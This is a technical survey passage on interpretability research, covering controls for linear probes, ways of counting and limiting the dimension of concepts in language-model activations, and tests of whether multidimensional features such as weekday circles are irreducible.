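The most direct answer to Cover's count is to test the probe on texts it did not see in training. A probe that has fitted coin-toss labels on 4,000 texts will get about half of the next thousand right. A perfect fit is not enough because, as Cover also showed, a new point is usually ambiguous when there are fewer training points than twice the number of dimensions. Some hyperplanes that fit all the training labels put the point on one side, and others put it on the other. He noted that his analysis ignored two things that can make the right answer more likely, which are that real categories cluster and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them.

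Gupta and colleagues tested a weekday subspace on held-out data. They took 49,678 excerpts from web text that ended in a weekday, fitted the subspace on about a third of them, and examined the rest. The held-out activations fell into seven clusters with almost nothing in between, which would not have happened if the clusters were an accident of the first sample.

Testing on held-out data can't rule out that a probe is detecting a second property that accompanies the concept in both the training and held-out samples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes trained to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation) reached 100% on held-out problems by layer 32 of a language model. The separation came entirely from differences in how the problems were formatted.

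A permutation test did not expose the mistake. In this test, the researcher shuffles the labels many times, trains a new probe each time, and counts how often it does as well as the original. The reasoning probes passed with p < 0.0002 on 5,000 shuffles. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and both reasoning and format, so the test rules out a lucky fit but doesn't show which of the two properties the probe detects.

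A more careful shuffle can hold a suspected confound fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from models' written reasoning to separate states that led to success from those that led to failure. Success rates varied with position in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged.

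It measured AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every success ranks above every failure. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher. Position therefore cannot explain the result, but a confound that varies between questions at the same position, such as difficulty, still could.

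Another kind of control replaces the concept itself with an unrelated one. Engels and colleagues found that writing "very early" or "very late" before a day moved Mistral 7B's activations toward the previous or the next day, which suggested that the weekday circle also stored the time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, of at most 6.3 degrees for clock times. But phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, produced shifts of about the same size. The size of the small shifts is therefore no evidence that they carry information about time, although they still might, since they went in the expected direction.

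### Control tasks and untrained networks

Most words in held-out natural-language text also occur in the training text, so a part-of-speech probe might score well by learning facts such as that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the network has computed about the sentence. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probe to predict these tags. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

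They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. They differ widely in how well they memorise random tags. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites such results as a reason not to rely on probe accuracy alone. With 45 tags, a linear readout needs at most 44 dimensions. Limiting it to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 points on the random ones.

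Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to part-of-speech tags. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and non-linear probes for a word's dictionary form and inflection in modern language models. In English, the non-linear probes were usually no more selective than the linear ones, and often less so. When they were more accurate on dictionary forms, much of the gain seemed to come from memorising. In Turkish, however, the non-linear probes were more selective in several model families.

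*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised selectivity on the grounds that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned selectivity's assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In its experiments, accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. A low control score may therefore mean that the probe is weak, or that the activations make it hard to tell which word is present.

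Selectivity also doesn't detect a confound like the format of the reasoning problems. A probe that has learned the format will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective. High selectivity can come from any property that predicts the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

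Untrained networks provide a different baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but passed them through layers with random weights. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, against 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% for its second. The second layer was barely more accurate than the random layers, but its selectivity was 31.4 against their 20.6, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words. The baseline was more informative for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, where a probe reached 79.9% on the random layers and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

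A higher score on the trained network than on an untrained one shows that training made the concept easier to recover, but not that the model uses it. Even if the scores are equal, the trained network may organise the information differently.

None of these controls determines how large a concept's subspace should be, and language models show a trade-off like the one for HuBERT's speaker subspace. *H-Probes* (2026) looked for tree-like structures in language models and varied the number of principal components available to its probes. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probes improved with more components, up to 50, but removing the subspace they found then had less targeted effects on the model's output. The experiments used 10 components, which made the probes somewhat less accurate but the subspace easier to interpret.

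## Limits on the dimension of a concept

Anyone who wants to limit a concept's dimension first has to decide how to count it. Researchers use at least three counts, which can disagree about the same concept:

- The rank of the linear readout is the number of directions a matrix needs in order to recover the concept's value.
- The span is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the concept's points, usually the average activation for each of its values.
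- The intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters that fix a point's position on the concept's manifold. It is one for a curve and two for a surface.

Suppose a network stores a quantity t, between 0 and 1, at the point (t, t², t³). The intrinsic dimension is one, because t alone determines the point. The readout has rank one, because the first coordinate is t. But the curve spans three dimensions, because no plane contains all of it. Continuing the list up to t⁷⁶⁸ gives a one-parameter curve that spans the entire activation space of GPT-2 small. A limit on intrinsic dimension therefore does not limit the dimension of the subspace. It is also a weak constraint by itself, since a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points.

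### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve of this kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the new breaks, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line.

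A linear probe on the activations after the first layer accounts for 98.5% of the variance in this count, so a readout needs only one direction. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the second layer's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve within the space of the six principal components that held 95% of their variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, since the count fixes the position on it.

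Six dimensions is a much stronger finding for the 150 counts than it would be for the seven weekdays, because 150 averages could need 149 dimensions, while seven need at most six. Any activations that change gradually with the count should compress somewhat, but the six dimensions also affect the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

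They give two reasons why the model uses more than one dimension, the first of which is resolution. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one are 0.87 from their neighbours, but 150 points would be only 0.04 apart, so a little noise would make 42 characters hard to tell from 43. On a single ray, keeping a fixed gap between neighbours would make the vectors for large counts far longer than those for small ones. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep all the points 1.41 apart, but would need 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through six dimensions is a compromise, since it can be longer than a circle of the same radius and so leave more room between neighbours.

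The other reason is that an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, has to compare the current count with the line width. It rotates the curve for one until it lines up with the curve for the other at a small offset, so that the match is closest when the line is almost full. If the counts lay along a single dimension, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and the comparison would have no natural threshold.

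The number of dimensions a concept seems to need also depends on the range of values studied. Gurnee and colleagues studied the number of characters left on the line only for values below 40, where two components held 92% of the variance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's activations for character counts with a fixed three-dimensional helix, made of a circle in one plane and an axis for the count. The fit was much worse when the counts ran from 20 to 300, with an R² of 0.18. A researcher who had looked only at short lines might have concluded that three dimensions were enough.

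### A helix for whole numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) set the dimension with a formula instead of a share of the variance. They studied how three language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99, focusing on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix multiplied by nine functions of a: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 10 follows the last digit, and the period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the formula gives a number at most eight dimensions.

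To test the formula, they gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced the activation for the first number with the fitted point for another number, and measured how much the model's score for the new answer rose. Replacing the whole activation raised the score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, the top nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

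Nine dimensions chosen by a formula thus did more than nine chosen for their variance, which suggests that variance is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. But the principal components did better on three of the five other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, they scored 6.65 against 5.16 for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have structure that the helix leaves out. Nine is therefore an estimate of how many dimensions GPT-J uses to represent a number when it adds, and other tasks may need more.

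For these examples, the three counts compare as follows:

| Concept | Rank of a linear readout | Span | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday on a perfect circle | 2, to tell the days apart | 2 | 1 |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1, to predict the count | 6, for 95% of the variance | 1 |
| Whole number on the fitted helix | 1, to predict the number | 8 | 1 |

### How many directions to erase

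Erasing a concept can take more directions than reading it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) works out how many directions one has to remove before every linear probe fails. A probe fails if it does no better than giving every input the same scores, under any convex loss. The usual losses for training probes are convex.

*LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* proves that all linear probes fail exactly when every class has the same average activation. Half of the proof is short. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation. If the loss is convex, replacing the varied scores within a class with their average can't increase the expected loss. So a probe does no better on the real activations than it would if each one were replaced by its class's average. If those averages are all the same, the probe would then give every input the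 same score, so it can't do better than a constant prediction.

To count the directions, we write the labels as K columns of zeros and ones, one per class, and take the covariance of each column with the activations. For class j, this gives the vector

pⱼ(μⱼ − μ),

where pⱼ is the share of inputs in the class, μⱼ is the class's average activation, and μ is the overall average. A linear map makes the class averages equal exactly when it sends all K of these vectors to zero. The number of directions it has to remove is therefore the rank of the covariance matrix. The vectors sum to zero, so the rank is at most K − 1. For weekdays on a perfect circle it is two.

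An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues compared it with LEACE on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech tags. After 20 rounds, the older method had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. This difference affected what the experiment seemed to show about BERT, because removing 360 dimensions disrupted its predictions most at layer 6, while removing 17 disrupted them most at layer 11.

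Erasing a small subspace can still make a model's predictions much worse. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69.

The number of dimensions depends on how the investigator describes the concept. If we treat the character count as a single number, the labels form one column, and removing one direction is enough to stop least-squares regression from predicting the count. If we treat it as 150 classes, we may have to remove up to 149 directions. If we remove only the one direction, a probe might still detect whether the count was close to 40, because the rest of the curve would remain.

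LEACE can also miss a concept that the activation carries, because the covariance between the two has rank zero whenever the class averages coincide. Suppose one direction measures how favourable a film review is, with harsh reviews at −1, lukewarm ones at 0 and glowing ones at 1, and suppose harsh and glowing reviews are equally common. Let the concept be whether the reviewer has a strong opinion. Strong and lukewarm reviews both average zero, so the rank is zero and LEACE removes nothing. The concept can still be recovered by checking whether the coordinate is far from zero.

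Some linear scores can remain useful too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. Suppose nine in ten members of one class score 1 and the rest score −9, while every member of the other class scores 0. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9, because a random member of the first class outscores a random member of the second 90% of the time.

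Belrose and colleagues doubt that hiding concepts from linear probes has a practical counterpart for non-linear ones. They conjecture that hiding a concept from all non-linear probes without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They note that, in the worst case, activations could carry a concept in encrypted form.

### How many large subspaces fit

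The dimension of a feature's subspace is also limited because many features must fit into the same d dimensions. Suppose two features have subspaces of dimensions a and b, with a + b greater than d. Their bases together contain more than d vectors, so these vectors are linearly dependent and the subspaces share a nonzero vector. Scaled to length one, that vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the subspaces can't be δ-orthogonal for any δ below 1.

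In GPT-2 small, at most one feature can therefore have more than 384 dimensions. If the subspaces must be exactly perpendicular, their dimensions can add up to at most d, so there is room for d/k features of dimension k. In GPT-2 small, that is 768 lines, 384 planes or 128 six-dimensional features. Superposition requires far more than d features, so their subspaces cannot all be perpendicular.

Engels and colleagues estimated in an appendix how much room the overlap creates. By a standard result, at least e^(Cdδ²) lines can be pairwise δ-orthogonal, where C is a constant. For subspaces of dimension k, they proved that at least

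(1/k) × e^(Cdδ²/k²)

can be, with a different constant. Their proof sorts nearly perpendicular lines into batches of k and lets each batch span a subspace. Interference adds up within a batch, so the lines have to be about k times closer to perpendicular than the subspaces do, which puts k² into the exponent. If we ignore the change of constant, a δ that guarantees a trillion lines guarantees only about 500 planes, and not even one six-dimensional subspace.

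The upper bound given by Engels and colleagues hardly depends on k. Their proof arrives at e^(C(d − k)δ² log(1/δ)), which differs from the bound in the theorem's statement. In GPT-2 small, going from lines (k = 1) to planes (k = 2) changes d − k from 767 to 766. They acknowledge the large gap between their upper and lower bounds, and argue that if the lower bound is close to the truth, models have a strong incentive to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

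The lower bound is probably too low. Choosing subspaces at random gives many more than the batches in the proof do. As long as k is well below δ²d/4, the number of subspaces that can be pairwise δ-orthogonal still grows exponentially with dδ².

The average dimension also has an upper bound. Let N be the number of features, k̄ their average dimension, and S the sum of the projection matrices onto their subspaces.

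1. The trace of S, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is Nk̄. Since S has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, their squares add up to at least (Nk̄)²/d.
2. The same sum of squares can be split into one term for each ordered pair of features. A feature paired with itself contributes its dimension. Two different features contribute at most δ² times the smaller of their dimensions. The total is therefore at most Nk̄ × (1 + (N − 1)δ²).
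3. Putting the two together gives k̄ ≤ d × (1 + (N − 1)δ²)/N. As the number of features grows, this approaches δ²d.

The ceiling for a very large number of features is then:

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (d = 768) | 1.9 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096) | 10.2 | 41.0 | 163.8 |

With δ = 0.05, GPT-2 small could not hold a very large number of features if they were all planes. This restriction is real and follows from conditions already in the multidimensional superposition hypothesis. But it limits only the average dimension, so a few features could have far more dimensions, and it depends on δ, for which Engels and colleagues give no value.

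### Interference and linear accessibility

The largest acceptable δ depends on how many features are active at once and how later layers read them. Garg and colleagues quantified this for one-dimensional features. Suppose n of m possible features are active, and each active feature can shift the probe reading for another feature by up to δ. These shifts can add up to about nδ, so δ must be around ε/n to keep the error below ε. For a fixed ε, randomly chosen directions achieve this in a space whose dimension is proportional to n² log m.

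They also proved that linear readouts can't do much better, since any arrangement needs at least on the order of (n²/log n) × log(m/n) dimensions. For a million features with a hundred active, and ignoring constants, the two formulas imply that linear readouts need at least about 20,000 dimensions and that 138,000 are enough, compared with about 920 for non-linear decoding.

Substituting δ = ε/n makes the ceiling on average dimension about dε²/n². Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, each active feature contributes a vector of length one, and the model can tolerate an error of 0.5. The average feature could then have about ten dimensions if ten features are active, but fewer than three if twenty are. A limit like this is based on what the network has to do, but a researcher would need to measure n and ε to use it.

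Garg and colleagues also show that the vector representing a feature only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the probes for the other features, not to the vectors representing them. For example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), which are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −4/3) still gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but its length is 1.67, so it magnifies noise in the activation. Garg and colleagues prove that if the representing vectors and the probes all have length close to one, the representing vectors must be nearly perpendicular to each other.

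The ceiling of δ²d therefore holds only for networks whose features are δ-orthogonal. The argument about d/2 applies more broadly. If two features can each take every value in their subspaces, a vector that lies in both could have come from either, and no readout, linear or not, could determine which. Even this argument does not apply to features confined to curves, because two curves can span overlapping subspaces without meeting.

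### Independent parts whose dimensions add

Breaking a concept into independent parts can greatly reduce the number of dimensions it needs. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to both the weekday and the month. A full table has 7 × 12 = 84 entries, one for each combination. If the two are independent, the model needs only the 7 weekday and 12 month probabilities. Each set sums to one, so 6 + 11 = 17 numbers determine all 84 entries.

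*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) applies this idea to belief states, which are a model's probabilities over the hidden conditions that could have produced a text. According to Engels and colleagues, Shai and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on data from a simple random process represents its predictions in a multidimensional fractal pattern. With several independent processes, representing every combination of states takes as many dimensions as the product of the numbers of states. A factored representation gives each process its own perpendicular subspace, so the dimensions add. For ten processes with three states each, the full representation takes 59,049 dimensions and the factored one takes 20.

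The paper shows that if the parts are independent, a linear map can take the larger representation to the smaller one without losing information. Its Factored World Hypothesis is that networks will use the smaller one. The measures of dimension also differ in the table of combinations, where the possible beliefs about weekday and month span all 84 dimensions but have an intrinsic dimension of only 17. In the factored form, both measures are 17.

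A linear probe can read the probability of "Tuesday in March" directly from the full table, where it is a single entry. In the factored form, that probability is the product of two numbers, which a linear probe can't compute exactly. A researcher could therefore test the claim that a model stores the weekday and the month separately, whereas the claim that it stores them somewhere in an 84-dimensional subspace would be true whichever form the model used.

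### Choosing a cutoff

Whether a dimension is low depends on what it is compared with. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with the number of values the concept can take, and by that standard the character count is clearly low-dimensional, at 6 out of a possible 149. The weekday circle is too, at 2 out of 6. This comparison is informative because the averages for unrelated categories would generally fill all the available dimensions. Comparing the dimension with d is less informative, because the averages for any seven categories span less than 1% of the dimensions in GPT-2 small. The concept itself sets the K − 1 limit, so researchers don't have to choose one, but the class averages in every network satisfy it.

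Most of the numbers above depend on a chosen cutoff. The character count has six dimensions if the threshold is 95% of the variance in the averages. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out each of the 150 counts, the top six components held only 82% of the variance in its weights, so a 95% threshold would have given more than six dimensions. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah warned against dismissing the components that a cutoff leaves out. He suggested that if a manifold looks clean in its first few principal components, the rest may seem to be noise but may be essential to keeping its points the right distances apart.

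A cutoff based on the model's behaviour also requires a choice. The helix achieved about 86% of the effect of replacing the whole activation, and someone has to decide whether that is enough. Methods that search for a subspace by intervening on the model also require someone to choose its dimension. Measuring complexity in bits would replace a fixed cutoff with a penalty for each extra dimension.

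A dimension limit is still useful. The claim that two components hold at least 90% of the variance between the weekday averages could be false of many networks, even though the 90% figure has no special basis in the theory. But the researcher has to fix the threshold before looking at the data, or at least report how the result changes with the number of dimensions. Otherwise they can always raise the limit until the claim holds.

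A limit on dimension is also not enough if the readout can be any function. A model with a fixed maximum text length can receive only finitely many texts. In exact arithmetic, projecting their activations onto almost every line through activation space keeps distinct activations separate, just as projecting the seven weekdays onto a slightly tilted line keeps them separate. A sufficiently complicated function could then recover every concept the activations carry from a single number, so even a limit of one dimension would exclude nothing. A limit on dimension excludes something only when combined with a limit on the readout, such as requiring it to be linear or to tolerate noise.

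Even with both limits in place, the dimension of a subspace doesn't determine how many features it holds. A plane can hold a single circular feature or two unrelated one-dimensional features.

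## Tests of whether a multidimensional feature can be split

Suppose one axis of a plane in activation space encodes how formal a text is and the other encodes how favourable it is. A researcher could call the plane a two-dimensional feature, but if the two quantities are unrelated, grouping them adds nothing. Engels and colleagues excluded such groupings from their multidimensional superposition hypothesis by requiring every feature to be irreducible. This requirement might also exclude the full activation space, which groups together everything a network encodes at one layer and position.

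### Independent parts and parts that never occur together

A multidimensional feature f turns each input on which it is active into a list of numbers, so many inputs produce a cloud of points. To test whether f splits, we rotate the cloud with a matrix R, shift it by a vector c, and divide the resulting coordinates into two parts, a and b:

Rf + c = (a, b).

The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and dividing point makes it separable or a mixture:

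- Separable means that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing one part gives no information about the other.
- A mixture means that p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1 and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. On a share w of the inputs, b is zero and only a varies. On the remaining inputs, the points lie somewhere else.

If no choice works, the feature is irreducible.

Engels and colleagues give dog breed as an example of a mixture. In a one-hot encoding, each breed has its own coordinate, so a poodle might be (1, 0, 0), a beagle (0, 1, 0) and a husky (0, 0, 1). If a is the poodle coordinate and b is the other two, then b is zero for every poodle and a is zero for every other dog, so a and b are never both nonzero.

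A Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud is always separable. In two dimensions it may form a tilted ellipse, in which one coordinate tends to rise with the other. Rotating the axes to line up with the ellipse removes the correlation, and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent.

Engels and colleagues also give the example of a place's latitude and longitude. The two often occur together, but they regard them as independent, and therefore as two features. Across real places, latitude and longitude are only roughly independent. A place near 150° west is likely to be in Alaska or French Polynesia, so its longitude gives some information about its latitude.

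A circle on which every angle is equally likely is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other, and they still do after any rotation because the distribution stays the same. It also isn't a mixture, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have probability zero.

A circular feature can be split in some cases if it has only a few values. Suppose a network places four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, with spring at (1, 1), summer at (−1, 1), autumn at (−1, −1) and winter at (1, −1). Each coordinate is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, independent of the other. The feature therefore splits into two yes-or-no features, one for winter or spring and one for spring or summer, even though the seasons are in order around a circle.

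### The separability and mixture indices

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I(a; b) is the mutual information between the parts, meaning the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. The minimum is over all ways of rotating and dividing the feature. A low value means that some rotation makes the parts nearly independent.

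The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. Each choice of v and c defines a thin strip across the cloud, in which v·f + c is less than ε times its typical size. The index is the largest share of the points that any such strip can hold. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's summary of work in this area, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses one axis on 60% of inputs and the other axis on 40%. A strip along the first axis holds 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.60.

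An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues computed both scores only for two-dimensional point clouds. For the separability index, they tried 1,000 rotation angles and estimated the mutual information at each one by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. For the mixture index, they set ε to 0.1 and used gradient descent to search for the strip containing the most points.

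The scores of some ideal shapes give a scale for judging the weekday cluster from GPT-2:

| Cloud of points | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 |
| Circle with every angle equally likely | infinite | 0.22 |
| Heptagon with seven equally common corners | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Square with four equally common corners | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weekday cluster in GPT-2, as measured | 0.95 | 0.475 |

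Neither index is enough by itself. For example, a Gaussian has a lower mixture index than a circle, although the Gaussian is separable and the circle is irreducible.

Seven equally common points in a plane always have a mixture index of at least 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line can pass through any two of them. Under the exact formula, a heptagon is therefore a mixture with w = 2/7, and any other finite set of points is also a mixture. Engels and colleagues treat the formula as equivalent to saying that a and b are never active together, but that is a stronger condition. If the line passes through Monday and Tuesday, b is zero for those two days, but most of the other days have non-zero values for both a and b. An exact weekday heptagon is therefore reducible under the formula, even though it doesn't meet the stronger condition.

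In the measured weekday cluster, a single thin strip held almost half the points. This may be because some days are more common than others, or because the points vary in their distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues compare the cluster with others in GPT-2 rather than setting a threshold for either index. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, their plot shows that most clusters have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4. If so, the weekday cluster's separability index is unusual, but its mixture index of 0.475 is fairly ordinary. The comparison is rough because the plotted scores are averages over several planes, and 0.475 comes from only one.

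Without a threshold, some of their test cases are also hard to interpret. They had labelled one artificial cloud irreducible, but they describe it as likely to be a mixture at a mixture index of 0.259, even though the weekday cluster has a higher index.

### The search through sparse autoencoders

To find candidates without choosing a concept in advance, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation x from a few dictionary vectors. The rebuilt activation is Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors and z = ReLU(Ex) lists how active each one is (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). Training minimises

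‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active entries in z),

with a smoother penalty in place of the count.

The search relies on how an autoencoder would represent a circle. Two dictionary vectors would span the plane, but reconstructing almost any point would require both. With more vectors, the autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by placing many of them around the circle and using only those near the current point. Engels and colleagues tested this on an artificial circle. An autoencoder with two dictionary vectors used both on every point and had a penalty of 1.93, while autoencoders with ten spread them around the circle and had penalties of about 1.27.

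Neighbouring vectors on a circle have a high cosine similarity, so a search for groups of similar vectors should find the circle. The steps were as follows:

1. Group the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only its vectors, and ignore any activation in which none of them is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations and project onto the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
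4. Compute both indices in each plane and average them.

On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, a version of this procedure recovered both almost exactly. In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters, inspected about half of them by eye, and found the circles for days, months and years. They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by (1 − mixture index) × separability index, and the clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively.

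Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 tries, so the scores do track something the researchers had noticed by eye. But an alternative ranking, based on a cluster's position in separate lists for the two indices, put the months 105th and the other two clusters 8th and 12th, which makes the months a much weaker case than the days of the week and the years. Several clusters also scored higher than the days of the week without having an equally clear meaning.

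In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked each of 65,536 dictionary vectors to its two most similar neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so they stay linked, and days on opposite sides join the same cluster through the days between them. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters and again found circles for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features that looked interesting.

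The threshold of 0.5 partly determines how large a feature can be. The weekday cluster was stable over a range of thresholds, but below that range its vectors merged with most of the dictionary, and above it they split into separate clusters. The GPT-2 search used a preset number of clusters instead, which averaged about 25 vectors each, and a cluster can't span more dimensions than it has vectors. The clustering therefore limited the dimension of candidate features before they were tested for irreducibility.

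Engels and colleagues also scored only planes. They list several possible reasons for finding so few interpretable multidimensional features: most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, or few such features may exist.

Even the weekday cluster is closer to a cone than a flat circle. Its first principal component measures intensity, or how strongly a weekday is present, and the radius of the circle in the next two components grows with it. Intensity could be independent of the day, but no rotation would separate them, because intensity multiplies both coordinates of the circle. Under the exact definition of separability, they would therefore form a single three-dimensional feature. Describing each point by its radius and angle would separate them, but the definition doesn't allow that change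 of coordinates.

### Continuity between weekdays

In the plots from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, most weekday activations gathered at the seven corners of a heptagon, with little between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues used the phrases "very early" and "very late" to test whether Mistral 7B could also use the space in between. "Very early" moved the activations toward the previous day, and "very late" moved them toward the next. They plotted these shifts at layer 30, in the plane that best showed the seven days, and reported similar results for "morning" and "evening".

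The definition of irreducibility doesn't require continuity, but filling the gaps would lower the mixture index. Among the ideal shapes in the table, the index falls from 0.29 for a heptagon to 0.22 for a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues add that continuity would make the circle look more like a feature that represents time.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues with phrases such as "very rainy" showed that small shifts of this kind need not carry information about time. The clusters in Mistral 7B offer other evidence, from ordinary text. Activations for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and those for "winter" lay between December and January. These steps are larger and more meaningful than a slight shift from Monday. But "weekend" might lie between the two days simply because it activates separate one-dimensional features for Saturday and Sunday, since adding those features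 also gives a point between them.

In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah suggested that, besides continuity, the choice between one multidimensional feature and several one-dimensional ones could depend on whether the manifold has a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describe it especially naturally.

For weekdays, the two considerations conflict. "Weekend" and the early and late phrases suggest that intermediate positions are meaningful, but the seven tight groups make the days' directions a natural basis. Neither consideration limits the feature's dimension, because a continuous curve can twist through every dimension of activation space.

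### Independent features that no rotation separates

The definition can also fail to split features that are independent. Suppose two features take values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. The sums of the two feature vectors fill a rhombus. If a rotation made the coordinates independent, the points would fill a rectangle, but no rotation turns this rhombus into a rectangle. The pair isn't a mixture either, because no line through the rhombus contains a positive share of the points. The definition therefore counts the two features together as a single irreducible feature.

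Stretching the plane would turn the rhombus into a square and separate the features, but the definition allows only rotations and shifts. The resulting mistake matters little if the directions are nearly perpendicular, as the superposition hypothesis requires, because the rhombus is then almost a square and its separability index is close to zero. It matters more when directions overlap substantially, or when many small overlaps add up.

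Engels and colleagues concede that their definition is purely statistical, meaning that it depends on how the points are distributed and not on what the network does with them. In an appendix, they describe an alternative based on interventions. For a given set of prompts, a projection P defines a "representation space" if replacing the part Px of one prompt's activation x with the same part of any other prompt's activation always makes the network give the other prompt's answer.

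The identity matrix always passes this test, since it replaces the whole activation. A representation space is therefore called minimal only if no projection of lower rank also passes, which excludes the full space whenever a smaller subspace is enough. A minimal space with more than one dimension is reducible if it splits into perpendicular parts that the rest of the network can process separately, with outputs that add up to the same answer.

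Engels and colleagues did not adopt this version because it needs a particular set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without choosing a task first. The minimal dimension can also depend on the prompts. For example, if the prompts mention only Monday and Tuesday, a single direction may be enough even in a model that represents all seven days on a circle.

### Dividing the whole space by neighbor distance

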